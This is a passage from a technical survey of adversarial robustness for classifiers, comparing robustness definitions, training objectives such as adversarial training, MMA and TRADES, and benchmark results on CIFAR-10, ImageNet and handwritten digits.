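Ten points are few for fitting a line, and another set of test queries could give a different slope. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false if users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running that many. A rare group of queries unlike any in the sample would not affect the line, just as a finite sample can miss the classifier's jump inside a tiny ball.

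Developers also search for rare failures directly. Jones and colleagues warn that an optimiser may find failures too improbable to occur in use and miss others that will occur. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) therefore compares methods for sampling examples of a behaviour in proportion to their probability under the model's own distribution. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that draws ordinary outputs, keeps those with the behaviour and trains the model further on them. For a behaviour that appears once in a million outputs, the baseline needs a million draws on average for each example it keeps.

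## Should robustness be measured to the model's boundary or to the nearest mistake?

The minimal perturbation Δ(x) is the distance to a changed prediction, but a changed prediction isn't always a mistake. Suppose the true class in the five-sample example is positive from 0 upwards and negative below. Moving the sample at 0.5 to −0.1 changes the prediction to "negative", which is correct there. Δ(0.5) is only 0.5, even though this classifier is never wrong.

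Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three meanings of failure at a perturbed input x′:

| Meaning | Condition for failure | What an evaluator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | class(x′) ≠ class(x) | The classifier's answers |
| Corrupted instance | class(x′) ≠ true class of x | The true class of each sample |
| Error region | class(x′) ≠ true class of x′ | The true class of every perturbed input |

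Δ(x) and local robustness use the prediction-change meaning. Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance meaning, because it compares every answer with the label of the original sample. Under the error-region meaning, robustness is the average distance to the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls the error-region meaning "exact-in-the-ball" and notes that researchers have studied it much less than the corrupted-instance one.

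The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree wherever the classifier labels the original input correctly. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if no permitted perturbation changes the true class. Both conditions roughly hold when an accurate image classifier is tested with changes that people can't see, so the distinction often goes unmentioned. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because neither of the others guarantees that the perturbed input is misclassified.

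### Rules that list too many features

The three meanings can give very different distances even for simple classifiers. A monotone conjunction lists some of the input's bits and answers "positive" only if every listed bit is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 20 of 100 bits and the learned rule lists all 100. About half the bits of a random input are 0, so changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flips. Causing a mistake takes only about 10, because turning the zeros among the true rule's 20 bits into ones makes the true answer positive while the learned rule still answers "negative".

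Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for random inputs and a learned rule that lists k bits, the average distance to a changed prediction is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. The corrupted-instance average is between k/4 and k + ½. The average distance to a mistake depends instead on the length of the learned rule or the true rule, whichever is shorter, and is at most one more than that length. If the two rules are identical, no mistake exists and the distance is infinite.

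FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, produces this mismatch. It starts with all the bits on its list and removes a bit whenever it is 0 in a positive training example. A 20-bit rule is positive for only about one random input in a million, so a training set of 7,232 examples almost never contains a positive one and the list stays full. In experiments with 100 bits, Diochnos and colleagues measured an average of about 50 flips under the first two meanings, but only about half the number of bits in the true rule under the error-region meaning. The learned rules were wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 random inputs, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the mismatch.

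They also tested an algorithm that lists at most eight bits, and its rules averaged about 4 flips under all three meanings. When the true rule has 20 bits, FIND-S looks about 12 times as robust as this algorithm by prediction change, but only about 2.5 times as robust by distance to a mistake.

Robustness in the error-region sense can also be much harder to learn. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) proves that no algorithm can efficiently and robustly learn monotone conjunctions from uniformly random n-bit inputs if an attacker may flip substantially more than log n bits. Long conjunctions are almost never true on such inputs, so many different ones label every input in a realistically sized sample negative, but an attacker can still reach inputs on which they disagree.

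### Moving the cut-off

The example classifier predicts "positive" when the predicted probability of the positive class is at least 50%. Raising this cut-off to 90% moves the boundary from 0 to ln 9, or about 2.20. Unlike a confidence threshold, the cut-off changes the predicted class, so the classifier now misclassifies the samples at 0.5 and 2.

| Cut-off | Boundary | Samples misclassified | Mean distance to a changed prediction | Same mean, mistakes counted as 0 | Mean distance to the nearest mistake |
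|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 | infinite |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.04 | 1.16 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3 | 4.10 | 2.64 | 0.80 |

By the mean of Δ, the 90% cut-off makes the classifier more robust, although it is now wrong on two of the five samples. Counting those two as zero, as the corrupted-instance meaning does, lowers the mean to 2.04, below the original 2.10, so the classifier counts as less robust. But this correction isn't reliable. At 99% the classifier is wrong on three samples, yet the corrected mean rises to 2.64 because the two negative samples are now far enough from the boundary to outweigh the three zeros.

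A higher cut-off lengthens the distances on the negative side of the boundary and shortens those on the positive side. At 90%, the average for the two negative samples has risen from 2 to 4.20, while the distance of the positive sample at 4 has fallen from 4 to 1.80. If "positive" means malware, the higher cut-off makes it easier for an attacker to disguise a malicious file, even though the overall average distance has increased. Separate averages for each class would show this.

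The distance to the nearest mistake gets worse with every increase in the table, but it too has a weakness, because it measures how close mistakes are and not how many there are. At a cut-off of 50.1%, the error region is a strip only 0.004 wide, yet the mean distance drops from infinity to 2.10.

### When ε reaches into another class

A fixed limit can reward wrong answers. With ε = 0.6, the sample at 0.5 counts as robust only if the classifier labels every input from there down to −0.1 positive. The correct classifier doesn't, so its robust accuracy is 80%. A classifier with its boundary at −0.25 scores 100%, although it mislabels every input from −0.25 up to 0. At ε = 0.75 or more, no classifier can meet the requirements for both the sample at −1 and the sample at 0.5.

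Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, remove the conflict by changing the definition. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if the classifier agreed with a reference, such as a person, on the original input, and the perturbation changes the classifier's answer but not the reference's. They prove that if the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of this adversarial error still gives the lowest possible ordinary error, so accuracy and robustness don't compete. Fawzi and colleagues' bound from the distance between class averages limits Δ, so it doesn't limit robustness in this sense.

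Under the usual definition, the same result requires a margin, meaning that the most accurate classifier's prediction must not change within ε of any input that can occur. Suggala and colleagues illustrate this with points spread over two squares that are 2 apart, where 30% of the labels in each square are wrong at random. A linear classifier trained for robustness kept the minimum error of 30% up to ε = 1, half the gap. For larger ε, its error could rise if training weighted robustness heavily enough.

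A classifier can still lack robustness under their definition. They construct linear classifiers that spread small weights over many irrelevant features. The ordinary error of these classifiers is at most two percentage points above the minimum, but small changes to the irrelevant features, which don't change the reference label, cause mistakes on at least 95% of inputs.

For linear classifiers, the distance to such a mistake has a formula. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, allow only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. If the true score is w*·x and the classifier's score is w·x, the perturbation has to be at right angles to w*. The smallest one that changes the prediction has an l2 size of

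|w·x| / ‖w⊥‖₂

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to w*. For the earlier linear classifier with weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 10, Δ was 2. If the true class depends only on the component with weight 4, the attacker can change only the other one, and the distance rises to 10/3, or 3.33. If w and w* point in the same direction, no such attack exists. Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the true class fixed, so a search limited to these perturbations can miss some genuine mistakes.

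### How far apart the classes are

Whether the usual limits reach into other classes depends on the data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest l-infinity distance between images with different labels:

| Data set | Usual ε | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
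| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For the last two data sets, they excluded a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances are more than twice the usual limit. The CIFAR-10 distance is smaller than the one Risse and colleagues reported, which lowers the maximum ε from about 34/255 to 27/255.

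If the classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust up to r exists. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that chooses the nearest class. An input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle and that the trade-off seen in practice comes from training methods.

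The proof assumes that whole classes are separated, but the measurements cover only the images in each data set. The proof also doesn't show that anyone could find the classifier from a realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe a problem in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples.

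Separation is also less common outside image data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 data sets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels, mostly where the features had been reduced to yes-or-no values.

### Models that ignore real changes

When an image of one digit is gradually changed into the data set's nearest example of another, people can recognise the new digit long before the change is complete. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter the digit people see but not the classifier's output. They took an image, found the closest image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and changed the first towards the second as far as their limit on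 the size of the change allowed. One of them also altered images by hand. They asked 40 people to label the results, and counted a change as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit.

At ε = 0.3, this worked for 21% of the automatically altered images and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, it worked for 37% and 88%. Half the separation that Yang and colleagues measured for digits is 0.37, so a limit of 0.3 passes their test, even though people can turn about a quarter of the digits into others within that limit.

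One network had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them. On the handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it uses the corrupted-instance definition of robustness, which counts the original label as right even when the image has become a different digit.

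Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance. It was worse in networks trained with a larger perturbation limit. Among images that people had relabelled at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size never did. People relabelled few images at that limit, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but every robust network they tested did worse than the ordinary one.

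Standard test images don't expose the problem because they are too uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this data set, even after changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the excessive invariance but didn't eliminate it. A better distance measure would also be hard to find, because if a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, choosing the class of the nearest labelled image would already solve the classification task.

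In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to train a digit network against both kinds of failure. They asked ten people to label 500 altered images because the generating algorithm's labels were unreliable.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct after attacks that keep the digit | Correct after changes to the digit |
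|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| On attacked images | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds at once gives a compromise between the two columns. Adding the relabelled images only after adversarial training worked less well, with 52.1% and 67.0%. Each robustness figure comes from only 100 images, so small differences mean little.

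The problem is extreme for digits at 0.3 or 0.4, but it also occurs at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.7% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named by their original label, and that some of these clearly showed an object of another class. Excluding all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

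Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would label all the other attacked images correctly. The estimate relies on three raters from the research team, which is a weak basis for an exact figure. Even so, a robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 would require some answers that people consider wrong. This perturbation limit is only about a seventh of the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes, so separation within a data set is poor evidence that a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged.

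When the perturbation limit is small, robust accuracy is still a practical proxy for the absence of mistakes, because it needs only the labels already in the data set. At larger limits, someone has to check whether the perturbed inputs still belong to their original classes.

### A limit for uniform binary inputs

In some settings, a classifier's error rate limits its average distance to a mistake. One example has inputs of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and measures a perturbation by the number of bits it flips. Diochnos and colleagues prove that for any classifier that is wrong on 1% of these inputs, the average distance to a mistake is at most about 1.17√n for large n, whatever the true rule. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips, or 1.2% of the input.

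The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how few neighbours a set of a given size can have. Among sets of bit strings, a Hamming ball, which contains all strings within some number of flips of a centre, has the fewest. The number of ones in a random string has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2, so if the centre is the string of zeros, the ball that holds 1% of all strings contains those with fewer than about n/2 − 1.16√n ones. A typical string has n/2 ones and needs about 1.16√n flips to enter the ball. A small correction for strings already inside, which need no flips, gives an average of 1.17√n. Any other error region of the same size is at least as close on average.

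The limit applies to every classifier except one with no errors, and greater accuracy raises it only slowly. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% raises it to about 1.86√n.

Diochnos and colleagues state that their result doesn't cover images. The result depends on concentration, the property that almost all inputs lie close to any set that holds even a small share of them. Uniform bit strings have this property, but photographs occupy a tiny and irregular part of pixel space. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate concentration from a data set (*Empirically Measuring Concentration*, 2019).

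*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a refined method to find an error region for CIFAR-10 that only 6.3% of images can reach with a perturbation of at most 8/255, compared with 18.1% in the earlier work. Concentration would allow a robustness of at least 93.7%, far above what trained networks achieve, so it explains little of their vulnerability. But the estimate lets errors lie wherever they do least harm, and a classifier with such errors may be impossible to learn. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must also account for the labels.

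The 93.7% is consistent with the estimate that people reach only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. For the 93.7%, only perturbed images that the classifier gets wrong count as failures, whereas AutoAttack also counts a correct answer as a failure if the image has changed class.

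## Which robustness objective should a classifier be trained and judged on?

Training needs a single number to improve. For robustness, that number has to combine many perturbations of each sample and then many samples. There are at least four ways to do this, where L is the loss, yᵢ is the label of sample xᵢ and s is a share chosen in advance:

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean distance | maximise (1/n) Σᵢ Δ(xᵢ) |
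| Smallest sample distance | maximise minᵢ Δ(xᵢ) |
| Adversarial training | minimise (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(xᵢ + r, yᵢ) : ‖r‖ ≤ ε } |
| Worst share of samples | minimise the average of the sn largest losses |

Madry and colleagues formulated adversarial training this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The maximum is inside the sum, so the objective is worst-case over perturbations but average over inputs. Lower losses on some samples can outweigh a higher loss on another.

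Training usually approximates the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step to raise the loss, then pulls the result back inside the limit. CIFAR-10 training typically uses ten steps, so each training iteration takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

The objectives rank classifiers A and B from the earlier example differently. A has a distance of 2 at all five samples, while B has 0.1 at one sample and 4 at the other four.

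| Quantity | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 2 | 3.22 | B |
| Smallest distance | 2 | 0.1 | A |
| Errors under attack at ε = 1 | 0% | 20% | A |
| Errors under attack at ε = 3 | 100% | 20% | B |
| Mean distance of the worst 20% | 2 | 0.1 | A |
| Mean distance of the worst 40% | 2 | 2.05 | B |

Adversarial training minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, so it can select a classifier that makes more errors. Suppose the logit gap at each sample equals its distance Δ to the boundary and shrinks by ε under attack. The loss is then ln(1 + exp(ε − Δ)). At ε = 1 it averages 0.31 for A and 0.29 for B, so minimising it selects B even though A makes no errors at that limit. This happens because the loss keeps falling as Δ grows well beyond ε, which lowers B's average. If all logits were ten times larger, A's loss would be almost zero and B's would be 1.80, so training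 would select A.

### Training for distance directly

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, aim at the mean distance itself. Their method, max-margin adversarial training, minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − Δ(xᵢ)) + β Σ L(xⱼ, yⱼ)

where the left-hand sum covers correctly classified samples, the right-hand sum covers misclassified ones, and β sets the balance between them.

Training by gradient descent requires the gradient of Δ with respect to the network's weights, θ. Let g be the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, and let r* be the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, where g = 0. For l2 distances and a smooth network,

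∇_θ Δ(x) = ∇_θ g(x + r*) / ‖∇ₓ g(x + r*)‖₂

If a small change in the weights raises g at the boundary point by h, the boundary moves away from the sample by h divided by the slope of g there. Training can therefore increase the distance just by making the correct class more likely at the nearest boundary point. ReLU networks and the l-infinity norm aren't smooth enough for this formula, but Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable step in the same direction still increases the distance.

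In practice, the method runs PGD from each correctly classified sample, then searches the line between the sample and the perturbed input for the point where the predicted class changes. It trains on that point if its distance from the sample is below d_max, and uses this distance as the starting size for the next attack on the same sample. Ding and colleagues also give one third of the weight to the loss on unperturbed samples. Without this, the loss became so flat around the samples that PGD was less effective at finding the boundary.

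With the limit d_max, training gains nothing by moving the boundary further from samples that are already at least d_max away. In the five-sample example, the plain mean keeps rising as the boundary approaches the sample at −1. If d_max is 1, so that larger distances count as 1, the mean is 0.9 for any boundary between −0.5 and 0, and it falls to 0.8 as the boundary approaches −1.

The mean of the capped distances is the area under the robustness curve from 0 to d_max, so the cap determines which part of the curve is counted. A has the higher mean at d_max = 2 and B does at d_max = 4, with the ranking changing at about 2.5.

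### Results against a fixed limit

Ding and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training at fixed limits. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for l-infinity changes, with all limits in units of 1/255. The last column averages the accuracy without an attack and at eight limits from 4 to 32, so it roughly measures the area under the curve of accuracy against limit.

| Training | No attack | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | Average |
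|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| Fixed ε = 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Fixed ε = 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| MMA, d_max = 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 26.9% |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 30.5% |

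MMA is much less sensitive to d_max than fixed-ε training is to ε. Raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowers ordinary accuracy by four points, whereas raising ε from 8 to 16 lowers it by 16 points. At ε = 24, the network does little better than guessing among ten classes.

Ding and colleagues attribute the failure at large limits to samples closer to the boundary than the limit ε. The worst perturbation of such a sample lies beyond the boundary, and lowering the loss there does not necessarily move the boundary away from the sample. Starting with a small limit avoids much of the problem. When they raised ε gradually from 0 to 24 over 50 passes through the data, the network reached 58.4% accuracy without an attack and 41.1% under attacks with a limit of 8.

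They also tracked the l2 distances of 500 training samples from the decision boundary. At the end of training with a fixed ε of 2.5, 37.8% of the samples were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% for MMA with d_max = 3. Training with the fixed ε had pushed other samples further than 2.5 away, so the distribution of distances was more like B's.

Stronger attacks weakened the case for MMA. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, tested published networks again:

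| Training | CIFAR-10, originally reported | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Digits at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' fixed limit | 47.0% | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| MMA | 47.2% | 41.4% | 91.4% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% | 92.8% |

On CIFAR-10, MMA did worse than standard adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) concludes that MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training under strong attacks, but the digit results are an exception. The CIFAR-10 test also used only one perturbation limit, about 8/255, and MMA's earlier advantage was at larger limits.

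### TRADES and the price of robustness

TRADES separates two kinds of failure that adversarial training treats alike. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the error under attack as

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of samples the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. In the five-sample example at ε = 1, the natural error is 0% and the boundary error is 40%.

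The training objective has one term for each:

minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) max { L(f(x), f(x + r)) : ‖r‖ ≤ ε }

The left-hand term compares the network's output f(x) with the label, while the other compares the outputs before and after the perturbation. Because the comparison between outputs needs no label, unlabelled samples can also contribute to it. The weight 1/λ sets how much ordinary accuracy training gives up for robustness. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.031, the results under a 20-step attack were:

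| 1/λ | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off gets worse at higher values. Moving from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by about four, while moving from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only six points and lowers ordinary accuracy by more than five. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, moving from 0.1 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by only 0.25 points.

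To show that a conflict between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, because every input is within ε of the other label. A constant classifier has an error of 50% on both measures. However, these perturbations change the true class, so the example is an argument against such a large ε rather than evidence that a robust classifier must make mistakes.

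### Different limits for different samples

A single ε can be too large for some samples and needlessly small for others. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) trains with a common limit for about ten epochs, then gives each sample its own limit, εᵢ. It raises εᵢ when an attack at that limit fails and lowers it when the attack succeeds. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) groups this method with MMA because both adjust the perturbation size to the sample.

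For B, these limits would settle near 0.1 for the fragile sample and near 4 for the others, so training would do little to make the fragile sample more robust. That is sensible if the image is ambiguous, but harmful if the boundary is badly placed. The method can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on whether the attack succeeded.

*CAT* (2020) also softens each sample's label in proportion to εᵢ, because the classifier should not have to predict with complete certainty on a sample that an attack has pushed to the decision boundary.

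Researchers disagree about which samples need more attention. The 2024 paper on vulnerability-aware budgets assigns larger perturbations to samples that are already robust. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the perturbation size for samples near the decision boundary hardly affects final robustness, while moderate perturbations for those samples improve accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

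Some training methods concentrate on vulnerable samples. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that adversarial training can move the decision boundary closer to many vulnerable samples while moving it away from others. Its method prioritizes the samples closest to the boundary, and it improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation limits. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) saves computation by attacking only selected samples, such as those with the smallest logit gaps.

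These findings are compatible if the main result is robust accuracy at one ε. A sample that cannot be made robust at that ε counts as one failure however close it is to the boundary, so ignoring it during training does not lower robust accuracy. If the smallest distance to the boundary matters, training should prioritize the vulnerable samples.

### Attackers with a shared budget

Distributionally robust training protects against a whole set of possible data distributions instead of only the one that produced the samples. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, let an attacker divide a perturbation budget δ unevenly among samples:

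( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖ᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ δ

As p goes to infinity, this constraint becomes the usual bound on the perturbation of each sample. With p = 1, it bounds only the average perturbation size, so an attacker can leave the hardest samples unchanged and use larger perturbations on others.

Suppose the budget is an average of 0.81 per sample, or 4.05 in total. An attacker can make two of A's samples fail with perturbations of size 2, but only one of B's, because the fragile sample requires 0.1 and the next would require 4. A's accuracy is then 60% and B's is 80%. If each perturbation were instead limited to 0.81, A's accuracy would be 100% and B's would still be 80%. At p = 1, the mean distance is the average budget per sample above which an attacker can make every sample fail. It is 2 for A and 3.22 for B.

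Real networks lose much more accuracy under a shared budget than under a limit on each sample. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) tested a 2024 network for the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. Its accuracy was 73.9% without an attack and 39.4% with the usual limit of 8/255 on each sample. With a shared budget of 8/255, its accuracy was at most 14.7% for p = 2 and at most 1.9% for p = 1. The result for p = 1 suggests that the network's mean distance is not much above 8/255. However, some of the perturbations are larger than 8/255, so the lower accuracy is relevant only if an attacker can make such changes.

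Training can use the same idea. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) gives each small batch of samples a shared budget, which is larger for batches whose outputs are more sensitive to perturbations. An attack divides the budget among the samples in the batch, and the network then trains on a loss similar to the TRADES loss.

The worst-share objective uses a different set of distributions. It gives extra weight to the samples with the highest losses but doesn't move them. Statisticians call the average of the largest losses the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* applies this average to random perturbations of one input rather than to samples. With its training method, averaging over a smaller share of the perturbations improves accuracy under attack but lowers ordinary accuracy.

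CVaR also provides a formula that connects sample averages to the worst case over a region. If an attacker can replace a share c of the data with any inputs at all, the highest possible average loss is

(1 − c) × (average of the largest 1 − c share of losses) + c × (largest loss at any input)

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives this result and credits it to earlier work. The attacker replaces the samples that have the lowest losses with copies of the worst input. The formula gives the ordinary average at c = 0 and the worst case over the region at c = 1. In the five-sample example at ε = 1, two samples fail and the region always contains an input that fails. An attacker who controls 10% of the data raises the failure share from 40% to 50%.

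### The best robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with networks trained without attacks. The table shows the results for the most robust network in each category as of July 2026. The last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy for all robust networks with a published ordinary version of exactly the same design.

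| Data and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network | Average cost, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that ordinary network often has a different design or more training data. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, although for CIFAR-100 this comparison includes only ten networks.

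Accepting lower accuracy on ordinary inputs is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough or their consequences serious enough. Suppose all errors are equally harmful and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is always wrong under attack. The most robust network loses 5.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 75.3 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. The same calculation for ImageNet gives a threshold of 16%.

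All four leading networks use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a trained network so that small deviations of its internal features from their average have no effect. An attack designed to get around this reduced the accuracy of an 18-layer test network somewhat more than standard PGD did, but most of the improvement from MeanSparse remained. The leaderboard figures may therefore be slightly too high. They are also old, since the newest network in the comparison dates from 2024.

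More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted in 2024, from trends across networks of different sizes, that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, which is also their estimate for people. They estimated that matching people with the methods of that time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations.

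### Do the measures improve together?

When a network starts with almost no robustness, training it at a fixed perturbation limit often raises its average distance too. TRADES trains at a fixed limit, but it also won a 2018 competition that ranked about 2,000 entries by mean l2 distance. Its mean was 11.4% above the runner-up's. The competition's attacks used only the predicted labels, so the true distances were probably smaller. In Ding and colleagues' table, TRADES also has a higher average over all limits than MMA, which was designed to raise that average.

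Among networks that are already robust, improving one measure of robustness can worsen another. Raising the perturbation limit used in training from 8/255 to 16/255 improved accuracy at 16/255 by ten points but lowered it at 4/255 by ten.

Robustness gained in one norm may not carry over to another. In Croce and Hein's tests on digits, training against l-infinity changes barely raised the mean l2 distance. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from the l-infinity leaderboard in three norms and reports finding worst-case failures that a test in one norm missed.

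None of these results shows an improvement in a region-wide bound. Adversarial training covers only the area around each training sample, and VHAGaR found vulnerable inputs that networks classified with high confidence, even when the networks had been trained on attacked images. A developer who needs a region-wide bound has to train for it, for example by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, and then verify it.

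### Choosing a measure

Four questions narrow the choice:

| Question | Answer | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input? | Ordinary use | Results on independent test samples |
| | An attacker | The worst case over all inputs the attacker can submit |
| How do failures count? | Each error adds its own cost | Robust accuracy, or the mean distance if effort matters |
| | One failure is enough | The smallest distance, or a region-wide bound |
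| Can the system reject low-confidence answers? | Yes | A region-wide bound above τ, and the share of inputs rejected |
| | No | Local guarantees, because the region-wide bound is zero |
| Does ε have a physical meaning? | Yes | Robust accuracy or a guarantee at that ε |
| | No | The whole robustness curve |

If only a range of plausible changes is known, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) suggests choosing a minimum acceptable accuracy and reporting the share of the range in which the classifier reaches it. For changes from 0 to 3 and a minimum of 90%, A scores 67% and B scores 3%. Lowering the minimum to 75% leaves A at 67% but raises B to 100%.

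A classifier can also stop attacks of known size by rejecting some of its answers. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the fact that a limited perturbation can't move an input far past the decision boundary. If the logit gap has Lipschitz constant C, an attack of size ε that changes the class must leave a gap of at most Cε. Rejecting every answer with a gap of Cε or less catches all such attacks, but also rejects harmless inputs near the boundary. Training the classifier to have larger gaps on ordinary inputs reduces these false alarms.

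### A sensor with a known error bound

Suppose the one-dimensional classifier receives readings from a sensor whose error never exceeds 0.4. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 is then the right measure, because ordinary conditions determine the input, each misclassification does separate harm, and the sensor's error bound sets ε. This accuracy is 100% on the five samples, so if they are true values, the classifier gives the right answer for every possible reading of them.

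The system can also check each reading as it arrives. If the reading is more than 0.4 from the boundary, the true value is on the same side and would get the same answer. Otherwise, the system can take another reading or ask a person, which would apply to 8% of readings if they are spread evenly from −5 to 5. A neural network would need a local certificate for each reading, which is much easier to obtain than a region-wide bound.

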